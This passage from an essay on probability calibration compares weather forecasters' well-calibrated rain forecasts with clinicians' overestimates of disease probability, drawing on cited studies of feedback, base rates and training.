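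Moore and Healy (2008) draw a related distinction between overestimation, thinking one did better than one did, and overprecision, being too sure that one's belief is accurate. The usual experiments mix the two, and overprecision is more persistent. Asking people for ranges measures overprecision more directly, because a person can give a far too narrow range without having any opinion about their own ability.

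### How much of the contrast remains

The question format explains much of why finance professionals look so much worse than weather forecasters. Most of the evidence against the professionals comes from the ranges they give, while the usual evidence for the forecasters comes from the probabilities they give for rain. The German professionals' 90% ranges contained the outcome 42% of the time, not far below the 50% typical in other studies, so they did badly at a task that nearly everyone does badly. If researchers had asked them for the chance that the index would rise, the gap between them and the forecasters would probably have been smaller.

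The executives' poor ranges were not just a product of how they were measured, however. The executives could have made them much better by looking up past returns. Weather forecasters also do better than most people at giving ranges. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported data suggesting that forecasters were not overconfident when they gave ranges for quantities such as the next day's high temperature, though they couldn't tell whether the cause was training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves.

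In bridge, random error may explain much of the flatness of the amateurs' curve, as it did in the example of the 1,200 judgments. But errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low would not make their forecasts eight points too high on average, so the amateurs were probably also somewhat optimistic. The experts were also judging whether contracts would succeed, so their better record can't come from easier questions about a different subject. They must have had sounder hunches or put more consistent numbers on them, and either would be a real advantage.

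The rarity of a disease and random error could produce much of clinicians' apparent overconfidence. How much depends on how common each disease was among the patients studied and how the doctors stated their confidence.

The measurement explanation counts more strongly against the idea that people in general are overconfident. When two-choice questions on familiar subjects were chosen at random, the average confidence of students with no special training was within a few percentage points of their accuracy. Good calibration on an easy format is therefore less remarkable than the standard list of calibrated professions suggests, and an explanation of the forecasters' success has to account for more than a small average gap between confidence and accuracy. The forecasters' probabilities matched the frequency of rain across the scale, whereas the Konstanz students, even on the random city questions,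 were underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end.

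## Did feedback make weather forecasters calibrated?

Weather forecasters are the best-known evidence for the idea that outcome feedback makes experts calibrated. They state a probability of rain, and within a day or two they know whether it rained. But they have also had records of their past accuracy, computer forecasts and long practice with numbers, and any of these could have made them calibrated.

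### The American rain forecasts

The US weather service issued rain probabilities in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the 1950s. It began a nationwide programme in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), and has routinely issued the forecasts to the public ever since.

*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) defines the forecast as the probability of measurable precipitation, at least a hundredth of an inch, at a typical point in the forecast area during a fixed period, usually twelve hours. A forecast of 30% for St. Louis means that any given spot in the city has about a 30% chance of rain, not that there is a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the city. The official rain gauge is used to determine whether measurable precipitation occurred. Forecasters on a shift typically cover three periods, such as today, tonight and tomorrow.

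Rain forecasting is about as kind as a learning environment gets by Hogarth's standards. Forecasters see the outcome whether they said 10% or 90%, unlike an employer, who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The forecast also has no effect on the rain, unlike the typhoid doctor's examinations, which infected his patients.

Forecasters get less feedback than it seems, though. Those in Denver rotated between public forecasts and other duties, such as aviation, so each took more than six months to work about thirty public shifts. With three forecast periods per shift, each made perhaps 150 rain forecasts a year. If a forecaster uses ten different probabilities, each comes up about fifteen times a year on average. A forecaster who says 70% when the true rate is 60% would need roughly 96 such forecasts to detect the error by the two-standard-error rule. Making that many would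 take more than six years, and the forecaster would have to remember them all.

A printed summary avoids this problem. By 1967 the service's Central Region, which covers the middle of the country, was producing a verification printout, and its staff had written a guide to improving rain probabilities with it. Forecasters there were getting performance feedback as well as outcomes within two years of the programme's start.

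The forecasters had little formal training in probability, so if they were calibrated in the 1970s, classroom training is unlikely to be the reason. In 1972 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the business professor Robert Winkler sent questionnaires to the service's forecasters and received 689 replies. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, found that the forecasters were somewhat confused about what the probabilities meant, and recommended teaching them probability and statistics. About half the forecasters were also influenced by how they thought the public understood the numbers. Some of these moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, and others moved them toward the base rate.

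### Early evidence of calibration

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from the public programme and from experiments that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable". Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, report that the rain forecasts Murphy and Winkler examined had a skill score, or improvement on the base rate, of about 31%.

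One of the experiments tested forecasters on ranges, the format in which financial executives do badly. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four experienced Denver forecasters predicted high and low temperatures. Two of them gave one range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the temperature and another they thought had a 75% chance. They built each range from a series of even-odds judgments, starting with a temperature they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Of 132 actual temperatures, 45% fell within the 50% ranges and 73% within the 75% ranges.

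The other two forecasters instead took a range of fixed width around their best guess and stated the chance that it would contain the temperature. They gave ranges five degrees Fahrenheit wide an average probability of 60%, but only 46% of these ranges contained the temperature. For nine-degree ranges, the figures were 80% and 66%. With two people in each group, Murphy and Winkler couldn't separate the effect of the format from differences between individuals.

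The good ranges give some support to the feedback explanation. Denver forecasters did not normally attach probabilities to temperature ranges, so they had little practice at it. But on every shift they had seen how far off their temperature forecasts were, and a person who knows the usual size of their errors can work out how wide a range should be.

### Two years at Zierikzee

None of this shows that feedback caused the calibration, because nobody compared forecasters who got feedback with forecasters who didn't. The closest study to a causal test followed forecasters in the Dutch town of Zierikzee, who gave probabilities for two years. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared their first year with their second, after they had received feedback on their performance. Onkal and Muradoglu cite this study and a 1985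 study by Murphy and colleagues as field evidence that calibration feedback works.

The forecasters had seen how the weather turned out throughout the first year. If feedback on their calibration then improved their forecasts, they learned something from a summary of their record that they had not learned from outcomes alone. That would count against the simplest version of the feedback explanation, in which prompt and clear outcomes are enough to make forecasters calibrated.

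The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. By the second year the forecasters also had another year's practice at stating probabilities, and the paper's title accordingly mentions experience as well as feedback. The weather also differs from year to year, which can change calibration even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose forecasters give an event an average chance of 30% in both years, and it happens 20% of the time in the first year and 27% in the second. Their error falls from ten points to three, although their average forecast hasn't changed.

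Practice alone may not improve forecasting much. In *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (2013), American university students made repeated forecasts, and their skill soon levelled off. A contest with prizes had mixed effects at best. But these results concern how well students predicted the weather, not how well they judged their own uncertainty, and students taking one course are a poor guide to how professionals perform.

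A stronger design would have given the summaries to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters while both halves forecast the same weather. Laboratory experiments on feedback have used designs like this, though with easier tasks and less experienced people.

### Thirteen million forecasts

The largest test of American rain forecasts came long after the programme had become routine. Bickel and colleagues collected almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared the National Weather Service with two private providers, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The table shows their results for April to September, when rain is harder to forecast.

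| Provider and days ahead | Average forecast | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| National Weather Service, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | 22% |
| The Weather Channel, 1 day | 22.5% | 21.8% | 33% |
| The Weather Channel, 3 days | 19.2% | 21.8% | 20% |
| The Weather Channel, 8 days | 24.9% | 22.1% | −9% |
| CustomWeather, 1 day | 26.0% | 32.4% | 31% |
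| CustomWeather, 3 days | 30.7% | 32.4% | 26% |
| CustomWeather, 8 days | 28.8% | 32.6% | −10% |

(CustomWeather's forecasts cover 24 hours and the others' cover 12, which is why it "rained" more often for CustomWeather.)

Weather forecasters are famous for their calibration, but most of the National Weather Service's probabilities failed the researchers' strict test of it. Of its one-day forecasts, only those of 10% and 90% passed. With so many forecasts, even a small error was enough to fail. If a provider says 50% on 10,000 occasions, the event must happen on 48.7% to 51.3% of them for the forecasts to count as calibrated.

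The size of the errors is more informative. In the Northwest, the probabilities stated in one-day forecasts were typically about five percentage points away from the observed frequencies, which is close enough for most everyday plans. This estimate comes from the forecasts' skill score. Resolution contributed about 0.41 and the final score was 0.395, so miscalibration lowered the score by about 0.015. Multiplying that by the uncertainty of the weather there, 0.158, shows that miscalibration raised the Brier score by about 0.0024, and the square root of 0.0024 is about 0.05.

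Some of the remaining error came from how the National Weather Service displayed its forecasts, not from the forecasters' judgment. Its website did not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displayed 10%. Bickel and colleagues treated a blank as 0%, since most readers would. If forecasters thought the chance was 10% on three days out of ten and the site showed nothing, treating those blanks as 0% would alone lower the average forecast by three points, which is the whole shortfall for forecasts one day ahead. The shortfall three days ahead is six points. Blanks would explain all of it only if the site left out a 10% chance on six days out of ten, so other causes probably contributed.

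Rounding seems to have contributed too. When forecasters gave probabilities in the middle of the scale, it rained more often than they predicted, and adding five percentage points to one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have improved them. Bickel and colleagues suggest reading "40%" as anything from 40% to 50%.

### Errors that nobody corrected

The private forecasts had stranger errors. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, which was more often than when the company forecast an 80% chance. The company also avoided forecasting a 50% chance because it believed viewers would think it didn't know. But in a country where it rains on about 22% of days, a 50% chance means rain is more than twice as likely as usual, so the policy withheld useful information.

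Bickel and Kim found a larger error in an earlier study of the same company, which covered 42 American cities from November 2004 to January 2006. On the 4,930 occasions when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Over thirty such days, a forecaster who believed the 20% would expect rain on about six and see it on one or two.

Bickel and Kim suspect that the company's software caused the poor calibration. Meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering a probability. The software then adjusted the temperature, chance of rain and other quantities as little as possible to fit the new description. It counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. A meteorologist could therefore have judged the chance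 of rain very well without the published forecast reflecting it.

Forecasts for more than six days ahead were worse. The Weather Channel's meteorologists rarely adjusted these, so the public got the computer's output. In the earlier study, the two most common forecasts for eight days ahead were 0% and 60%. Nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability was forecast. CustomWeather's long-range forecasts were poor for a similar reason. Geoff Flint, the company's founder, told the researchers that its data for those days contained no proper rain probabilities, so it had to derive them from predicted rainfall.

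Rain is harder to predict nine days ahead than one day ahead, but the companies could still have been calibrated by keeping their forecasts close to the base rate. They could also have recorded how often it rained after each forecast and published those frequencies instead. Bickel and colleagues calculate that this would have given every lead time a positive skill score.

The outcomes of the long-range forecasts were as clear as those of any other rain forecast, and they arrived within two weeks. They made no difference because nobody compared them with the forecasts and adjusted the probabilities. A kind environment makes learning possible, but someone still has to use the feedback and be free to change the forecasts.

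### Were the forecasters copying a computer?

Forecasters might also be calibrated because they pass on probabilities from a computer that somebody else has calibrated. In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler tested how computer forecasts influenced fifteen experienced forecasters, nine in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. The forecasters first wrote down their own probability of rain, using all their usual information except the computer's probability. Then they looked at the computer's probability and gave a final forecast.

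After seeing the computer's forecast, the forecasters moved only about 20% of the way toward it on average, so one who had said 30% and saw 50% would have gone to 34%. Since they worked mostly in ten-point steps, they usually didn't change their forecasts at all. The final forecasts scored almost the same as the first ones. The computer's forecast might have had more influence if the forecasters had seen it before making up their minds.

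The Seattle forecasters were right to be wary of the computer's forecasts, which were too high. Any calibration the forecasters had did not come from the computer. When the computer gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 54% of the time. Its forecasts averaged 43% and the forecasters' final forecasts averaged 35%, but it rained 28% of the time.

The computer did better in Great Falls. The table compares its forecasts with the ones the forecasters made after seeing them.

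| Stated chance | Forecasters: how often it rained or snowed | Computer: how often it rained or snowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% | 22% |
| 40% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 49% | 44% |
| 60% | 41% | 48% |

The Great Falls forecasters gave rain or snow an average chance of 20%, but it fell 12% of the time. They were experienced, and the national programme was in its eighth year. The results come from a single winter, and many of the 2,646 forecasts cover the same weather in neighboring towns, so an unusually dry season could explain some of the gap. Even so, forecasters' reputation for calibration seems to fit the profession as a whole better than it fits every office in every season.

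It is harder to rule out computer forecasts as the source of forecasters' calibration in later years. By 1984 the National Weather Service was producing statistical probability forecasts for many kinds of weather, and its forecasters could consult them. A forecaster who starts from a well-calibrated probability and changes it slightly will be fairly well calibrated without having learned much from outcomes. We therefore can't tell from the 2008 to 2010 forecasts how much of the calibration came from the forecasters themselves.

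The Weather Channel's meteorologists edited the forecasts for the next six days but not those for later days. Bickel and Kim credit them with adding considerable skill because the edited forecasts were much better, but nearer days are also easier to forecast. Calibration is a fairer comparison because it need not get worse further ahead, and the results were mixed. The meteorologists, or their software, removed the strange peak at 60% but added the false 20% forecasts.

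### Tornadoes and other rare events

Rain is common enough for forecasters to learn from, but many kinds of dangerous weather are not. Suppose a forecaster doubles the chance of rain, saying 60% when the true rate is 30%. By the same rule as before, about ten cases will reveal the error. Now suppose the forecaster doubles the chance of a tornado, saying 5% when the true rate is 2.5%. That error takes 156 cases to reveal:

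n = 4 × 0.025 × 0.975/0.025² = 156

A forecaster who sees five such days a year would need about 31 years. The outcomes are also less certain, because a tornado that crosses empty country at night may go unseen, while a rain gauge catches every shower that passes over it.

Early forecasting exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fit this pattern. Even inexperienced students gave sound and skilful probabilities, except for events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Their success with ordinary weather counts against the view that calibration takes years of feedback. It suggests that beginners can be fairly well calibrated if the weather is predictable and they are in the habit of stating probabilities, and that feedback is more important for correcting the errors that remain.

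### Questions outside the job

If forecasters had learned in general how far to trust their own judgment, they should be calibrated on other questions too. An experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73 suggests that they had trouble even with a question much like those they answered every day. Fourteen forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, and it should usually be higher, because a shower can miss one gauge and hit another.

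On 89% of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the same chance of rain somewhere in the area as at the gauge where they thought rain most likely. On another 8% they gave the area a lower chance, which is impossible because rain at any gauge is also rain in the area. Winter rain often covers a whole city, so some of the equal forecasts may have been about right. The forecasters' answers for individual gauges, the average gauge and the share of the area that would get wet were almost perfectly consistent with each other. They went wrong only on the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which public forecasts never required them to estimate.

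Meteorologists showed the same limit on general-knowledge questions, where Keren found they were no better calibrated than students. Tricky questions could make both groups look overconfident, but wouldn't explain why the meteorologists had no advantage.

The result counts against two explanations of the forecasters' success. If they did well because they were modest, or because daily practice had taught them what "70%" feels like, they should have done better than the students on any subject. They seem to have learned two things specific to the weather: how often it rains when the charts look a certain way, and how often their own forecasts of it have been wrong.

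## Why are clinicians' probabilities poorly calibrated?

Doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia are a standard example of poor calibration, even though judging whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia is much like forecasting rain. The doctor combines several imperfect signs to judge a yes-or-no event, makes such judgments often, and can check them with an X-ray.

### Pneumonia in an outpatient clinic

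In the classic study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted in 2009), doctors treating patients at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that those patients had pneumonia, apparently by a wide margin. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* cites a study, probably this one, in which doctors were on average 88% confident that their patients had pneumonia, but only 20% of those patients had it.

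The doctors still knew a good deal about pneumonia. They responded sensibly to differences in how well symptoms predict it, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. In a related project, *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues, 1982) found that experienced clinicians accurately judged the relative frequency of three cough-related diagnoses among outpatients. Evidently, a doctor can know how common a disease is and still greatly overestimate the probability that a particular patient has it.

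If estimates of 88% reliably correspond to an actual rate of 20%, anyone with the clinic's records could correct them without knowing any medicine. Why hadn't the doctors, who had seen many such patients, done so themselves?

### What the X-rays left out

One reason is that clinicians never saw many of the outcomes. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. The doctors favored signs that were associated with pneumonia among the cases their X-rays had found, although other signs, which were associated with pneumonia among all the cases, would have predicted it better.

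An invented example shows how this can keep a doctor following a wrong rule. Suppose 1,000 patients have coughs and 100 of them have pneumonia. The doctor trusts sign A, which appears in 50 of the 100, and neglects sign B, which appears in 80. Each sign also appears in 180 of the 900 patients without pneumonia, and within each group, having one sign doesn't make the other more likely. The doctor X-rays everyone with sign A and one in ten of the rest.

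| | All patients | Patients the doctor X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Have pneumonia | 100 | 55 |
| Have pneumonia and sign A | 50 (50%) | 50 (91%) |
| Have pneumonia and sign B | 80 (80%) | 44 (80%) |

Sign A now looks like the better clue because 91% of the pneumonia patients the doctor knows about had it. Another 45 patients with pneumonia, none of whom had sign A, went home without an X-ray. The doctor will keep ordering X-rays for patients with sign A, and the next thousand patients will seem to confirm the rule again.

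The doctor could discover the mistake from the X-ray results. Of the X-rayed patients, 22% of those with sign A had pneumonia, compared with 47% of those with sign B. But to notice this, the doctor would have to remember the patients whose X-rays were clear as well as those who had pneumonia.

Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski concluded only that incomplete feedback may perpetuate poor ordering of X-rays. Their caution is reasonable, because the data would have been the same if doctors had learned the weaker signs in medical school and ordered X-rays accordingly.

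Selective feedback better explains why clinicians favor the wrong signs than why their probabilities are too high. In the second of the 1982 studies, doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable. Doctors who ordered X-rays for patients they gave an 88% chance of pneumonia would have seen about four in five come back clear. If missing outcomes were the main reason for the inflated probabilities, the worst errors should be among the patients whom doctors sent home without an X-ray.

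### Five years of throat cultures

A family medicine programme in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, came close to complete follow-up. From 1978 to 1983, its doctors took a throat culture from every patient they saw with a sore throat, even if it seemed minor, and had to record whether they thought the patient had strep throat. *A Five-Year Experience With Throat Cultures* (Shank and Powell, 1984) compared their diagnoses with the culture results.

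| Doctor's diagnosis | Patients | Positive cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat | 959 | 294 (31%) |
| Not strep throat | 3,023 | 363 (12%) |

When the doctors diagnosed strep throat, they were wrong 69% of the time. They received regular feedback comparing their diagnoses with the cultures, yet neither the trainees nor the senior doctors improved consistently. The senior doctors' error rate for strep diagnoses was 45% in the first year and 62% in the last. Overall, the doctors were right about 74% of the time, and they would have been right more than 83% of the time if they had diagnosed no one with strep.

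Sore throats may be hard to diagnose by looking. Shank and Powell cite earlier research in which even the most reliable sign, swollen glands in the neck, was accompanied by a positive culture only 49% of the time. This would limit how well doctors could tell which patients had strep, but they could still have learned that their suspicions were right about one time in three. It is unclear whether they did, because they gave a diagnosis and not a probability. Under the guidelines, they were to choose "strep" when they were highly suspicious, which suggests that they expected to be right more often than one time in three.

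Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) asked 56 pediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the probability of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Doctors with more training were better calibrated for the X-rays but not for the cultures. Doctors learn the results of both tests, so access to outcomes can't by itself explain the difference. The signs of pneumonia may be easier to learn. However, the study compared doctors at different stages of training rather than following the same doctors over time.

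### Estimates that start too high

Doctors often overestimate the probability of disease before any test. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors and about half still in training. Each read four short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

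| Disease and test | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

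We can separate the error in the starting estimate from the error in interpreting the test. A test's likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward. For pneumonia, the practitioners' starting estimate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the ratio for a positive X-ray is about 2.6. The odds after a positive X-ray are therefore about 10 to 1, or 91%, so the practitioners' answer of 95% was fairly good given their starting estimate.

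They also misinterpreted some other tests. A positive stress test should have raised their estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to roughly 20%, but they raised it to 70%. After a clear mammogram, they left their estimate at 5%, when it should have fallen to about 1% or lower.

These comparisons use published averages rather than real patients' outcomes. Morgan and colleagues note that many of the practitioners worked in training programmes or academic hospitals, where disease may be more common. If a doctor learns from very sick patients and then judges a healthier one, the learning and target settings don't match. But even a large mismatch seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold error in estimating the chance of breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms or special risk factors.

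*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) found even larger errors about cancer among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who had an average of 17 years' experience. They put the chance of breast cancer before testing at 10%, compared with an evidence-based estimate of 0.2%, and the chance of cervical cancer at 5%, compared with 0.01%.

The errors are smaller in at least one hospital setting, intensive care, where staff closely watch patients on ventilators. *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2023) reports that the staff's median estimate of how often these patients develop pneumonia was 20%, compared with 16% in the evidence. Close follow-up may have helped, but 16% is also much easier to estimate than 0.01%, and the same staff overestimated the chance of pneumonia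 once they heard about particular symptoms.

### Treatment that seems to confirm the diagnosis

Doctors can't learn from a clear X-ray if they don't believe it. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, practitioners still thought pneumonia was 50% likely after a clear X-ray, and 72.5% of them would have prescribed antibiotics. If the patient then recovered, the doctor could take the recovery as proof of pneumonia, even though most coughs get better without antibiotics.

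In Cedar Rapids, 959 patients were diagnosed with strep, but only 294 had a positive culture. If nine in ten of the 959 recovered within a week of starting antibiotics, a doctor who judged the diagnoses by recovery would count about 863 of them as correct.

If this is why doctors overestimate disease, the errors should be largest for illnesses that doctors treat on suspicion and that usually clear up anyway. Pneumonia and urinary infections fit this prediction, since they had the survey's largest errors before testing, in percentage points. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely may be partly responsible. But the explanation doesn't work for breast cancer, because doctors don't treat healthy women for it and then take their good health as confirmation. It also can't account for the lack of learning in Cedar Rapids, because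 treatment given after the swab couldn't change what the culture found.

### Doctors and numbers

Keren's distinction between having a hunch and putting a number on it suggests another explanation. Doctors rarely have to state a probability, so their hunches may be better than their numbers. One participant told Morgan's team that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". The team also cites a study in which only 10% of practitioners reasoned with probabilities after recognizing a familiar pattern.

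One question in the survey required no medical knowledge. Respondents estimated how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000, about 50 healthy people would test positive along with the one who is ill.

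A physician's probability estimates can also contradict each other. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 physicians about an outcome that required two independent events to happen. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but 78.1% of the physicians gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of its parts.

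Lack of practice with numbers explains why the outpatient doctors could weigh symptoms sensibly and still state probabilities that were far too high. It also predicts that doctors will overestimate rare diseases and underestimate common ones, because people who are unsure how to use a scale tend to avoid its ends. *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (Schulman, Escarce and colleagues, 1992) found this pattern in estimates for 250 patients having a stress test. The physicians could tell broad groups of patients apart, but their estimates were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. The Istanbul doctors who gave cervical cancer a 5% chance, when the risk was one in 10,000, may have meant "very unlikely", but a patient who heard the number would think her risk was one in 20.

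But clumsiness with numbers can't easily explain the pneumonia estimates in the American survey. If the practitioners had chosen numbers erratically, their answers should have been widely scattered. Instead, the middle half fell between 75% and 90%, far above what the evidence supports.

A more systematic cause may be how doctors use normal findings. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (1983), concluded that doctors misuse normal findings when managing patients with acute coughs. One possible reason they discuss is that patients emphasize what is wrong with them. Suppose a patient starts with a 10% chance of pneumonia, has two abnormal findings that each double the odds, and has two normal findings that each halve them. The chance should still be 10%, but a doctor who ignores the normal findings will put it at 31%. This is slightly at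 odds with the 1981 study, in which doctors did respond to the absence of symptoms, though they may have responded too weakly.

### Confidence in easy and hard cases

In many medical studies, doctors rate their confidence in their own diagnosis instead of estimating the probability of a disease. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) cites one such experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013), in which 118 American internists received two easier and two harder written cases. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. More confident doctors requested fewer further tests, so misplaced confidence could stop them from discovering a mistake.

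Physiotherapists show a similar pattern. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025) had 127 of them assess simulated patients with back pain. They were underconfident on the easy case, with 76% average confidence and 94% accuracy. They were overconfident on the difficult one, in which cancer had spread to the spine, with 63% average confidence and 42% accuracy.

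Part of this contrast may come from tricky cases, which can inflate overconfidence here as they do in general-knowledge quizzes. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) included one plainly misleading case among its seven. On the other six, between 54% and 70% of participants were correct, with average confidence between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. On the misleading case, average confidence was still 6.3, but only 35% were correct. A ten-point rating isn't a probability, but most of these ratings were not far from the participants' success rates.

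Even without trick cases, confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) reports that physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases they solved and for the 51 they didn't. Skin specialists may do a little better. In a European study of facial melanoma, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), accuracy across three sets of possible diagnoses was 49%, 60% and 71% overall, and only four to seven percentage points higher (53%, 66% and 78%) among participants who felt mildly or very confident. Clinicians with more than eight years' experience were hardly more accurate than beginners.

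Confidence can also rise without outcome feedback. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reread them with help from an AI system. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upward, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so the second look alone may have raised the residents' confidence.

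### Giving clinicians the answers

Hospitals already give some surgeons report cards on outcomes such as patient deaths, but Kuhn and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for diagnosis. They tested the simplest form of diagnostic feedback with 69 Dutch trainees in general practice. Each trainee diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence, and a randomly chosen half saw the correct diagnosis after each case.

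Feedback made no significant difference to the trainees' calibration. On a scale where zero is ideal, their overconfidence was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback did make them less confident about cases they had diagnosed correctly. They seem to have learned that they were often wrong, but not how to tell which of their diagnoses were wrong.

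The experiment's other measure was the absolute gap between confidence and correctness on each case. It is a poor test of calibration because exaggerating certainty can improve the score, as it could in the Warsaw bridge experiment.

Kuhn's team set out to extend an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, which had found that the same kind of feedback did improve calibration. But the earlier experiment used easy cases, so participants who learned that they were nearly always right could have improved by giving high confidence every time.

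A study of chest X-ray diagnosis had a more encouraging result. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups. All of them diagnosed 20 X-rays, then another 10 without feedback. During the first 20, one group learned whether each diagnosis was right, a second learned this and also got an explanation of the correct diagnosis, and the third got no feedback.

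| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the last ten | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis with an explanation | 68% | 64% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from eight points to one and four because the interns became better at reading X-rays. Their confidence also rose, but by less. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns got better at judging themselves. They measured calibration by how closely confidence tracked accuracy from one intern to another, and by that measure feedback helped on easy X-rays but not on difficult ones, though the test included only two difficult X-rays.

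The most successful programme gave doctors more than the outcomes of single cases. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990), 11 experienced doctors at a student health service attended a lecture on sore throats, practised on simulated patients with computer feedback, and received monthly reports of the base rate, the percentage of throat cultures that were positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved. *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) described a similar programme that used a computer to teach 14 doctors a statistical rule for predicting strep throat, and called the results promising.

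The improvement carried over to real patients. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) compared a student health service in Pennsylvania, where doctors had this kind of training, with one in Nebraska, where they had only a standard lecture. The Pennsylvania doctors' overestimates of the probability of strep throat fell markedly, while the Nebraska doctors' estimates hardly changed. The doctors in Cedar Rapids had seen thousands of culture results without improving their diagnoses, but the Pennsylvania doctors also got a summary of the results and a rule for using them. Because they got all of the training at once, the trial can't show which part reduced their overestimates.

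Mistaken base rates alone may explain much of the poor calibration. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* (2024) reports on 25 physicians who estimated how often a rare form of pneumonia occurs in patients with weak immune systems and breathing failure. Their estimates were typically 16 percentage points too high, and experts on the disease overestimated too. After the physicians saw the results of a study, the error fell to two points. The exercise had no control group and shows only that doctors can repeat a figure they have just heard, so it is unclear whether they will still use it a year later.

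### The cost of missing a disease

Training improved the Pennsylvania doctors' probability estimates but did not reduce their prescribing. They gave antibiotics to 34.5% of patients with sore throats before the training and 40% afterward, a rise small enough to be due to chance. If they had been prescribing because they overestimated the probability of strep throat, the rate should have fallen.

Clinicians' high estimates may express caution. Missing a serious disease is usually worse than treating a healthy person, so a doctor may say "probably pneumonia" to mean "we should act as if it is pneumonia".

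Caution doesn't require an inflated probability, though. Suppose that missing a case does nine times as much harm as treating someone unnecessarily. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is the better choice when

9p > 1 − p

p > 10%

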